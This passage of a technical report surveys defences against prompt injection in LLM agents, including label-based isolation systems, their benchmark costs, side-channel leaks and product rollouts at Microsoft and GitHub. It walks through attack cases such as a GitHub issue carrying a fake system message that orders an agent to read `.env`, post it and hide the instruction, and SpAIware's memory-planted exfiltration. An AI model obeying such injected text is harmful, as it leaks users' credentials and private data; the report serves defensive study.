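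ROPE preserved much more of the agent's ability to complete tasks and let through only slightly more attacks. The reported drop in task completion is at most 7 points, which matches the results for the older models in the paper's main comparison, but the drop was about 11 points with GPT-5.4-mini and about 16 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, ROPE lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 43.3% and attack success from 59.1% to 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

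Two filters that look for suspicious text, PIGuard and ProtectAI, each cut task completion by between a quarter and a half on every model. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, removed harmless text that the agent needed. It blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time.

The loss in task completion is harder to justify when the model already resists most attacks. Without any defence, 0.3% of the standard attacks and 1.8% of the adaptive ones succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced the rate for adaptive attacks to 0.5%, but lowered task completion from 70% to 40%. Six rewrites take a determined attacker little effort, though, and in the Gray Swan competition described earlier, people found at least one successful attack on every model. A company has to decide whether it can tolerate a rare successful attack. It may be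 able to tolerate an unwanted Slack message, but probably not a transfer of its money.

### When the alternative is asking the user

All these comparisons assume that the unprotected agent may act freely. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this is unfair to isolation, because many products require a person to approve consequential actions. They propose counting the approvals. For *n* tasks, let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the number of approvals that the agent needs during task *i*. The completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task is

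*C*(*k*) = (number of tasks completed with *v<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *k*) / *n*

Earlier studies compared *C*(0) for the protected agent, which could not ask for help, with *C*(∞) for the ordinary agent, which ran every action as if someone had approved it. Kolluri and colleagues calculated both measures for each agent. In their tests, the ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential action, while the others needed it only for actions that failed a policy check. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, including those for Prudentia, a new agent built on FIDES.

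| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Plain taint tracking | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure, isolation does not reduce the number of tasks completed, and it interrupts the user less often. Prudentia completed as many tasks with no user approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals.

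The argument is sound for a company that would otherwise require approvals. It is weaker for people who let their agents act without asking, because their alternative is the unprotected agent. The calculation also assumes users approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Since people tend to click through frequent warnings, an agent that asks seven times may be safer in practice than one that asks 52 times.

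### Ways to recover completed tasks

A stronger model helps somewhat. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised FIDES's completion rate without approvals from 50.3% to 57.1%. Changing the planner's instructions so that it took the policies into account raised GPT-5's rate by another 16 points.

FIDES doesn't show its planner the rules, so the planner encounters them only when the program blocks a call. Prudentia includes each tool's policy in the tool's description, and its planner keeps track of its context's label. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. This makes it less likely to read text that would block a later step. For instance, it may have the quarantined model extract a fact instead of reading the whole document itself.

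GPT-4o, an older model, handled Prudentia's extra instructions poorly. It completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than with FIDES. Prudentia did better than FIDES with all three reasoning models tested.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which lets the planner read it without making the planner's context untrusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a restricted tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. If no restricted action will follow, Prudentia can read the email without asking, as it did in a task that only required finding a password-reset link for the user.

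Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision. A user who endorses the email without noticing an eleventh instruction has approved that instruction too, whereas a separate request for each call would have given the user another chance to notice it. Prudentia has no equivalent way to release confidential data in bulk, because Kolluri and colleagues judged that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

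Another approach is to make the labels or requirements more precise. *SPA* lists labeling individual fields and setting different requirements for different arguments as possible ways to recover some of its lost tasks. ROPE restricts only sensitive arguments and loses far fewer tasks than CaMeL, which suggests that setting requirements by argument works.

Labeling parts of a page is especially useful for a browser agent, because one page may contain both the site's own buttons and strangers' comments. Kolluri and colleagues tried this on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and everything the site itself provided as trusted. Prudentia needed no approvals and stopped every attack. With o4-mini, it completed 73% of the GitLab tasks and 64% of the Reddit tasks. The ordinary agent, which the injected text often confused,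 completed 65% and 36%. The user only wanted to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on the untrusted text.

*SPIDES* (2026) extends the method by having site operators label each element of a page. On its own benchmark, MicroNet, no attack succeeded against any of five models, even when the researchers assumed the worst possible behaviour from the model in control. The agent kept a high completion rate and needed fewer approvals than earlier defences with the same guarantees. However, an agent on the open web will visit many sites whose operators have not labelled their pages.

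Some tasks are impossible unless the planner gets some information from untrusted data. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer, its planner had no access to the screen, so it could not check whether a click had worked. They let it read yes-or-no answers about the screen. Because a planner could reconstruct everything from enough answers, they also limited it to 15 steps, 70 turns and five uses of any one variable.

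APPA, which lets an organisation set limits on exceptions in advance, deals with the problem after a check has failed. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, it looks for a permitted way to continue among the exceptions the organisation has registered. It can also start a separate branch of the agent to handle part of the work in isolation. So a blocked call doesn't have to end the task, and APPA's planner doesn't have to understand the policies as well as Prudentia's does.

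### Tokens, turns and delay

Isolation also takes more computation, because the agent makes extra calls to a quarantined model and needs longer instructions. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost of running their agents with GPT-4o. The figures below are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. A turn is one pass through the agent's loop.

| Agent | Cost per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
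| Plain taint tracking | 0.7 cents | 3.6 |
| FIDES | 2.2 cents | 5.7 |
| Prudentia | 4.7 cents | 7.1 |

FIDES cost about three times as much as plain taint tracking, and Prudentia about six times as much. Neither was designed to minimize cost. FIDES sends the quarantined model one query at a time and makes one tool call at a time, although current models can request several at once. Much of Prudentia's extra input consists of instructions and worked examples, which further training could build into the model. On WASP, where the planner did not need to open variables, Prudentia took about as many turns as the ordinary agent.

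Other designs add less overhead. The system in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) plans in isolation to protect agents from poisoned tool descriptions. On AgentDojo, it used 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, or 1.39 times as many under attack. It was slower than Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, but faster than DRIFT, which also has a model look for conflicting instructions while the agent works. Each task costs only a few cents, so the delay will probably bother users more than the price, particularly if the agent also has to stop and wait for their approval.

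## What can still go wrong inside an isolated design?

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Its guarantee covers copying, so it can stop an agent from copying a secret into a message to the wrong person. But an observer may still learn the secret from which actions the agent takes or when it takes them. Content can also mislead an agent without breaking any policy, and every check depends on correct labels.

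### Secrets revealed by a choice of action

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take one run of an agent, and let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls on stored data, including any messages it sends. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that *g* produce the same public data from both:

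if *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>public</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, then *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>public</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

The steps in *g* are fixed, so this test detects a leak only if one of those steps copies the secret somewhere public. It doesn't check whether the agent would have taken different steps if the secret had been different.

Brijesh Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a small example of what this misses. A fixed plan has a quarantined model answer a question about a stranger's email and the user's private notes. The plan then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers were in the plan from the start, so they count as public and every message passes the label check. But the email can instruct the quarantined model to answer 1 only if the notes mention, say, a job offer. The stranger then learns whether the notes mention one,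 although no message contains any part of them. Explicit secrecy permits this leak because sending a 1 has the same effect whatever the notes contain.

The example follows CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode that is meant to stop such leaks by labeling values with the conditions that control them, much as SPA's program-counter label does. FIDES labels the planner's decision to call a tool, but its policy on permitted readers checks only the information being sent. A planner that had read a secret could therefore reveal it by choosing which of two public documents to send.

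Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. They say noninterference would in effect forbid an agent to use any tool that may write to a public place once it has used a tool that may have read a secret. Web browsers make a similar compromise. Garby and colleagues consider the choice defensible but object that a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell an intended release from a leak.

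An attacker who can get a yes-or-no answer about a secret may be able to repeat the attack and learn more. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracking runs inside ordinary Python code, which retries failed attempts and is not itself tracked. If a policy blocks an attempt only for some values of a secret, each success or failure reveals one bit about it. Fourteen well-chosen attempts would be enough to identify a four-digit code.

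### Timing, early calls and refusals

Explicit secrecy also does not cover the timing of actions or the size of network packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can use both to identify the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model. Labels on data do not prevent this leak, because the agent has sent nothing to the wrong recipient.

Some agents save time by calling tools before they know whether they will need the results. An agent might look up flights to a city while it is still deciding whether to suggest a trip, and the travel site would learn of the user's possible interest even if the agent dropped the idea. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, compared twelve policies for such calls. Only changing or withholding the call before it went out reduced what an observer could infer. Lists of approved services, limits to read-only tools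 and filtering afterwards did not.

A refusal can also leak information. In an example from *Causality Laundering* (2026), an agent tries to open a file and is told that it lacks permission, not that the file is missing. The agent now knows the file exists, and an injection can make it pass that on. Dongol describes a similar case in which a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, so an attacker who sees the refusal's error message learns the setting. Hiding all refusals from the planner would probably reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, since planners such as FIDES's use refusals to find another approach.

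### Relative security

Noninterference is also too strict for agents whose job includes some disclosure. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant's replies to strangers then depend on her private data, which noninterference forbids. A release policy could allow this disclosure, but somebody would have to write one for each task.

Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same fixed plan under the same rules, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Let *D*(*A*) be the set of pairs of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by writing to agent *A* and observing what it does. Relative security requires

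*D*(agent) ⊆ *D*(reference)

An injection may reveal a difference between two secrets only if some message to the reference agent would also have revealed it. The idea comes from research on processors that execute instructions ahead of time. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this behavior to reveal data that a program would otherwise keep private.

Suppose an attacker emails Alice's assistant an order to send the calendar, without asking for a meeting, and the model obeys. This does not violate relative security, because a genuine meeting request would have got the attacker the same calendar. Now suppose the assistant also has a password-reset code from another task and obeys the attacker's order to include it. This does violate relative security, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

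Relative security can be too lenient about how much an injection reveals. Suppose a reference agent lets a stranger guess a four-digit code once and replies whether the guess was right. The stranger could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. The real agent therefore passes the test even if an injection makes it send the whole code, whereas the reference agent reveals only whether one guess was right. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this real agent. Neither version measures usefulness, so an agent that is not allowed to call any tools passes both.

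### When to revoke a tool and what to approve

A program can prevent an injected message by revoking the agent's sending tool, but it has to do so early enough.

| When the program revokes the tool | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| After the agent reads a stranger's email and then a secret | The model can send the secret before the program revokes the tool |
| After the email but before the secret | The model can send private data kept from an earlier session |
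| Before the email | No injected message can go out |

Revoking the tool just before the agent reads a secret is too late, because the model may follow the email's instructions at any point after reading them. Revoking it before the agent reads the email is safe, but also stops the agent from replying. An agent that handles one request after another must eventually get the tool back, and if the old email is still in its context, the model may follow the instructions then. The program therefore has to start a fresh model session before restoring the tool.

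User approval lets the agent send a reply after reading untrusted text, but an attacker can exploit an approval that isn't tied to specific content. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the content. If the model obeys an injected instruction before the plan reaches the sending step, it sends her private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so Alice's own reply never goes out.

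If Alice instead approves the exact message, an injected message can go out only if it is identical to hers. If the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the injected copy goes out one step early, and an attacker who can measure timing may still learn that the two match. This reveals much less than sending the data itself.

Relative security also shows what labels add to a dual-LLM agent. In the earlier example, where a quarantined model quoted the user's notes in a reply to a stranger, nothing recorded that the reply drew on the notes. With labels, the reply counts as private and the program blocks it. However, the program also blocks a harmless reply, because the model that wrote it had read the notes.

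### What the theorem covers

Dongol's main theorem concerns a program that waits until the agent first reads untrusted text, then revokes every tool that an injection could call and never restores any. Under this rule, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, even if the model obeys every injection. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof and the verdicts on 25 small example agents.

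The theorem assumes that each injection asks for a single tool call. It also assumes that whether the model obeys an injection does not depend on a secret or on an earlier refusal, although an injected email could easily include such a condition. If the model can run a whole injected program, revoking tools may not be enough, because the program could replace the text of a planned reply with a secret, which the agent would then send as planned. Discarding the injected program's changes to stored values prevents this.

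The theorem's most important limit is that it excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call, including the ordinary agent loop and FIDES. These agents have no plan fixed before they read untrusted text, so a reference agent would have nothing to follow. The theorem is therefore most relevant to designs such as CaMeL and SPA. Even for those designs, it covers only leaks, not an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

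### NeuroTaint and influence that leaves no copy

*Ghost in the Agent*, published in April 2026, argues that tracking has to follow influence through paraphrase, decisions and memory. Cai and colleagues give an example of each:

- A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report but to reword it. The diagnosis appears in the report in different words.
- A poisoned search result says that all findings must go to an outside address before any code runs. The agent calls a different tool from the one it would otherwise have used.
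- An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory, and a few days later another session includes it in a report.

The NeuroTaint system examines the log of a finished run. For each sensitive action, it collects the untrusted sources that could have led to it, including those that passed through memory. It then checks the action for content from those sources, using planted markers, shared wording and similarity of meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to assess whether the agent would have acted the same way with the source replaced by neutral text.

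The researchers compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is meant to influence a sensitive action in half of the scenarios but not in the other half. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 scenarios with influence and 16 of the 200 without. FIDES flagged 108 and 106 respectively, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups. The table gives results for some scenario types.

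| Kind of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content passes through several rewrites | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content affects only which action the agent takes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Content passes between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| The source is marked as trusted or has no label | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Source and action both appear, but without influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |

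### Is the comparison with FIDES fair?

TaintBench tests how well a system can work out from a log what influenced an action. FIDES is meant to block harmful actions, so it treats everything the planner has read as a possible influence. This causes false alarms, which in practice lead to the loss in task completion measured earlier.

Some of FIDES's misses seem to result from how Cai and colleagues ran it. They used it to detect paths from labelled sources to labelled actions. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Leaving those frameworks out raises the share of influenced scenarios it flagged from 54% to 68%.

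In the poisoned search result example, FIDES as designed would either hide the result from the planner or mark the planner's context as untrusted. If developers had listed sending data to an outside address as a consequential action, the policy would then block it, regardless of why the model chose it. The failures between sessions may not be inherent either. FIDES is designed to label whatever a tool writes, so a memory that kept those labels could pass them on to the next session, as SPA's memory does.

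NeuroTaint may also have had an advantage. It normally required a similarity score of 0.60 to report a match in meaning, but it required 0.95 under what Cai and colleagues call "safe-control policies". If those policies applied only to scenarios without influence, the stricter threshold would have prevented some false alarms there. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, the systems scored almost the same.

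The benchmark's answers are also fixed in advance, so they may not match what happens in a run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate for scenarios labeled as influenced fell to 55%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the agent refusing to carry out some attacks, which left no influence to detect in those runs.

The most important difference is that FIDES can block a payment before it happens, while NeuroTaint finds the problem after the money has gone. A company could use both, with NeuroTaint's audits helping it find sources it had labelled incorrectly for FIDES.

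### Misleading content that breaks no policy

Even a perfect record of what influenced an action would not show whether the information was true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates what influenced an action from what supports it, noting that a false entry in memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where an email makes a quarantined model write an empty summary and FIDES's policy lets the agent post that summary. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted, but then the agent could not post summaries of strangers' emails.

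*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a related attack, which it calls judgement manipulation. The attacker writes data that the agent must read to make a decision, and skews that decision without giving any instructions. For example, a contractor might fill a bid with irrelevant praise to influence an agent that compares bids. By the paper's standard, a decision should depend only on the task-relevant parts of the data. Integrity labels cannot enforce this, because the price and the praise in the bid come from the same contractor and have the same label.

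An attacker may be able to change an agent's decision without changing the content it receives. *ChronosAttack* (2026) delayed genuine tool responses so that they reached the model in a different order, and some agents made different decisions. In several cases, listing the same results in another order was enough to change the decision. The effect varied between models, and small delays could matter more than large ones. Waiting for all the results and checking whether the decision changes with their order reduced the attacker's control, but how well this worked also depended on the model.

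### Wrong labels

A source can be mislabeled as trusted because somebody trusted its owner and overlooked who else can write to it. Dongol points out that a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. These invitations let strangers put text in a calendar that the user owns.

Tool descriptions raise the same issue, since Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trusted. In one reported attack, which Dongol models, a malicious server hides an instruction in its tool's description for the agent to send the user's email to the attacker through a different, trusted mail server. Revoking only the malicious server's tools does not help, because the trusted server sends the message.

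Memory can carry a labelling mistake into later sessions. In SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, so loading the image sent them to the attacker.

Clearing the context between sessions does not stop this attack, because the program loads the memory into the new context. In Dongol's model, the agent leaks if the program treats the memory as trusted and leaves the image tool available. Treating the memory as untrusted stops the leak, but the agent then loses the image tool in every session that loads the memory.

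More detailed labels could reduce that problem by distinguishing what the user asked the agent to remember from what it saved while reading a web page. Choosing which parts of a context to label separately is still an open challenge, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). One of the paper's suggestions is to replace fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each source. These estimates could be wrong in the same way as the estimates of influence described earlier.

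## How are these defences built into products?

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub also added support for labels to two GitHub products. The GitHub MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, can attach labels to its results, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can track them. All three features are off by default. Developers who turn them on still have to decide how to label the data and which tools to restrict.

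### A malicious issue and a secret file

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public repository and can read issues, post comments, and read and write files. A stranger opens an issue that looks like an ordinary report of a failed build on a Mac. At the bottom is a fake system message claiming that the user has approved access to secrets. It tells the agent to read `.env` (a file that often holds passwords and keys), post the contents as a comment, and not mention the instruction.

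The developer has labelled issues in public repositories as untrusted and public, and file contents as trusted and private. The comment tool accepts only public information, and the file-writing tool does not run in an untrusted context. In the first version of the example, the main model reads the issue directly and follows the instructions in it.

| Call | Context before the call | Result | Reason |
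|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Trusted, public | Allowed | The developer listed this tool as always allowed |
| Read `.env` | Untrusted, public | Allowed | The developer set no limit on reading files |
| Post the contents as a comment | Untrusted, private | Blocked | The comment tool accepts only public information |
| Write a file instead | Untrusted | Blocked | The tool refuses untrusted contexts |

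The injection gets the agent to open the file, but the secret does not leak. Because the context is now private, FIDES would also block a harmless comment, such as a question about which software version failed.

Microsoft says in its introduction to the example that the agent can't comment while it has untrusted text in its context, but the comment tool's settings restrict only confidentiality. The issue could still make the agent post a phishing link, because the link contains nothing private. The developer could also block the comment tool when the context is untrusted, but then the agent couldn't reply to an issue after reading it.

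In the second version, which is the default, FIDES stores the issue in a variable, and the main model queries a quarantined model to find out what the issue is about. The quarantined model might write a request to read `.env`, but FIDES only stores the request as text. The main model doesn't see the issue itself unless it opens the variable, and then the same limits apply as in the first version.

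Microsoft's documentation describes the quarantined model's answer as going back into storage, but also as a summary that the main model can reason over. If the main model reads the summary, the attacker's instruction may get through, and the limit on comments would again have to protect the secret.

### What the developer has to supply

Developers must first label each source of data. They can label each item that a tool returns or give everything from one tool the same integrity label. Labelling each item takes more work but lets the main model see the trusted parts of a result while FIDES hides the rest. Confidentiality labels can be public, private, or a stricter level for personal data and credentials.

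Each tool that changes or sends something also needs a limit. A fixed limit works for public comments but not for a chat channel, where the audience depends on who has joined. For messages in Microsoft Teams, Microsoft wrote a policy that looks up the channel's members and compares them with the people allowed to read the message:

missing = members(channel) \ readers(message)

The result is the set of members who are not permitted readers. The policy applies three rules in order:

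1. If the agent's context is trusted, send the message.
2. If nobody is missing, send the message.
3. Otherwise, ask the user and identify the people who would gain access.

Suppose only two people are allowed to read a message about an upcoming announcement, and the agent has also read untrusted text. The policy lets the agent post the message without asking the user if the channel contains only those two people, but requires it to ask first if a third person has joined.

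Like the earlier rule for sending email, the first rule guards against injections but not accidents. If internal email counts as trusted, the agent could still post Priya's sales figures in a channel that includes Marco. A company that wants to catch such mistakes has to remove the first rule.

Many MCP servers provide no labels. Microsoft released a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and such a server and adds the labels. For each tool, a developer has to specify the format of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own workplace servers.

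A quicker method relies on annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. The agent can always use a tool that only reads from a closed system. It can use a tool that reads from the open web only if the arguments are public, because even a search query can reveal private information. The user must review any use of a tool marked as destructive. But the developer has to trust these annotations, and a hostile server could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

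Before enforcing any limits, a developer can run FIDES with blocking turned off and check the log for actions it would have blocked. The developer can then estimate how many legitimate actions the limits would prevent in that agent, which a general benchmark cannot show.

### Unlabelled tools and other weaknesses

When Microsoft released FIDES, it warned that a tool the developer forgot to label counted as trusted and public. An agent could therefore read a stranger's web page and keep all its permissions. In Microsoft's current documentation, unlabelled results are untrusted by default but still public, so a forgotten label can still expose a secret. In the triage example, if the developer had not labelled the file-reading tool and the main model could see the contents of `.env`, they would count as public and the agent could post them.

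The documentation gives a second rule for unlabelled tools, under which a result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. This suits a tool that only summarises its input, but for a tool that fetches web pages, it could mark a stranger's page as trusted because the user supplied the address. Developers can avoid relying on either rule by labelling every tool that brings in data.

Another weakness is that one untrusted issue in the main model's context restricts the rest of the run. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to individual messages, or that become less strict as the agent condenses its history. Relaxing them this way is risky because a condensed history may still contain an attacker's instruction. The quarantined model can also answer only one query at a time, with no follow-up conversation.

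Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Microsoft's release notes, records several changes to FIDES in November 2026. Version 1.25 blocks calls when a tool's policy is invalid, and now fills in hidden values only after the policy has approved a call. Version 1.26 handles messages from saved conversations more cautiously if they have no record of their labels. It also rejects a continued conversation if the conversation's records do not cover its whole history. A new experimental option lets an application label the messages that memory and similar components add to the context. Much of this work concerns material that returns from an earlier session, which is how SpAIware's instructions reached later conversations.

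FIDES is available only in the Python version of the Agent Framework. Microsoft's documentation lists a version for .NET, its other main programming platform, as coming soon.

### Do people read approval prompts?

FIDES normally blocks a call that violates a policy, but a developer can have it prompt the user for approval instead. Microsoft chose that setting for the triage example, so a user who clicks "approve" would publish the secret. The prompt shows the name of the tool and the label that caused the violation. Microsoft calls these prompts coarse because they don't show everything the labels record. A user who has asked an agent to answer bug reports may well think a request to post a comment is routine.

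In its documentation, GitHub calls the permission prompts in Copilot CLI "a key safety mechanism". Microsoft argues in its post on adding labels to agents that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance". Both can be right, since a prompt may be the only protection for a tool without labels and still be weak. Microsoft gives no figures for the loss of vigilance. The high click-through rates for browser warnings mentioned earlier support its concern, but those warnings involve a different kind of decision.

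If 99 of 100 requests are legitimate, a careful user will approve 99, so a high approval rate also doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The important measure is how often users refuse the harmful request, particularly after a long series of harmless ones. Labels can reduce the number of harmless requests users have to review, as in the tests of Prudentia. For agents in production, where mistakes have real consequences and the environment is untrusted, Microsoft recommends blocking the call outright.

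### Labels from the GitHub server

A developer turns on labels in the GitHub MCP server by adding a line to its configuration. The server only supplies the labels, so they have no effect unless the agent's program enforces a policy. In Copilot CLI, an experimental setting enforces policies only for selected tools from the GitHub server.

Microsoft's post treats issues in private repositories as trusted, but GitHub's code, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) from version 1.0.5 of the server, labels all issues as untrusted because an attacker may control their contents. It labels files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them. The stricter rule for issues is safer for an agent that works with outside contractors, but reading a colleague's issue can then prevent the agent from writing files.

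For private data, the server sends only the word "private" instead of a list of readers. The agent's program looks up the current readers on GitHub when it is about to send the data, so it doesn't rely on an old list that may include someone who has left the project.

The labels travel in an MCP field for extra information, which programs can ignore if they don't understand the labels. Microsoft said it would work with the MCP community on a proposal to support labels in the protocol itself. In July, GitHub (2026) announced support for the next version of MCP, but the changes it described concerned connections and scaling, not labels.

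### Filtering issues before the agent reads them

GitHub uses a different method in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a gateway removes content below a chosen level of trust before the agent reads it. The content's level depends mainly on its author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has accepted it.

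| Minimum level | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that have become part of the project |
| Approved | Also content from owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | Also content from outside contributors |
| None | Everything except content from blocked users |

According to GitHub's documentation, public repositories default to the "approved" level. The gateway would therefore remove the stranger's issue, and the agent would never see the instruction to open `.env`. The agent also couldn't sort the stranger's genuine bug reports. For agents that handle community reports, GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level, which lets in text from outsiders who have contributed code. A maintainer can also endorse a single issue by labelling it.

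FIDES lets an agent read a stranger's issue and then limits what the agent can do, whereas the filter withholds the issue but leaves the agent's tools available. The filter suits an agent that changes code and needs only reviewed material, but it is less suitable for triage, which requires reading strangers' reports.

The filter also doesn't control where private information goes. GitHub Next acknowledges that Agentic Workflows tracks data from private repositories but does not yet stop it from leaking. GitHub applies no filter to private repositories by default, and everything in them counts as approved.

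In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. An outsider could extract data from private repositories by posting a single malicious issue in a public one, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The attack is much like the earlier one on the GitHub connector. A limit on how confidential outgoing data can be is meant to stop this kind of leak.

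Labels and filters also have little effect if an agent can bypass the tools they cover. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) warns that an agent with access to shell commands could read keys and logs directly, then hide them in a public comment. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container (an isolated environment) with restricted internet access, and runs the gateway in a separate trusted container.

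### Separating users and sessions

Some of Microsoft's other changes keep users apart without relying on labels. In September 2026 Microsoft described two controls for agents hosted on Foundry, its cloud service for AI applications. User isolation determines whose data the agent may use, and session isolation determines where its code and files remain. The controls are independent, so a developer has to set both correctly. Either Foundry or the application can identify the user and the session. If the application does it, a mistake in identifying them could give one person another's data.

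Version 1.25 of the Agent Framework added a check for workflows that several users might share. According to the notes that Releasebot collected, the framework ties a running agent and its session to one authorization scope, such as a single user. It checks the scope before calling the model and refuses to run them for any other scope. The check doesn't cover information loaded from shared storage or custom tools that start workflows themselves.

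The same release stopped some workflows from reusing MCP sessions, because a reused session could carry information from one workflow to another. A week earlier, the framework had changed its Redis memory component to enforce the configured scope on every write and search. These protections are closer to the separate contexts and memories described earlier than to FIDES. Like Asana's server, they depend on ordinary code being correct.

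### A compromised release

FIDES runs inside the agent's program, so it can't protect that program from malicious code in the framework. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two unauthorized versions of the Agent Framework, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. These versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that build and test software, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026).

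The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the developer's program never used the framework. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, reported that the first upload was at 20:35 UTC and that both versions were gone from PyPI by 21:30. The package had about 41,000 downloads a week, and version 1.26.0 was the most recent safe one. Microsoft took the framework's code repository offline as a precaution. On 25 November it said it had no confirmed date for restoring access.
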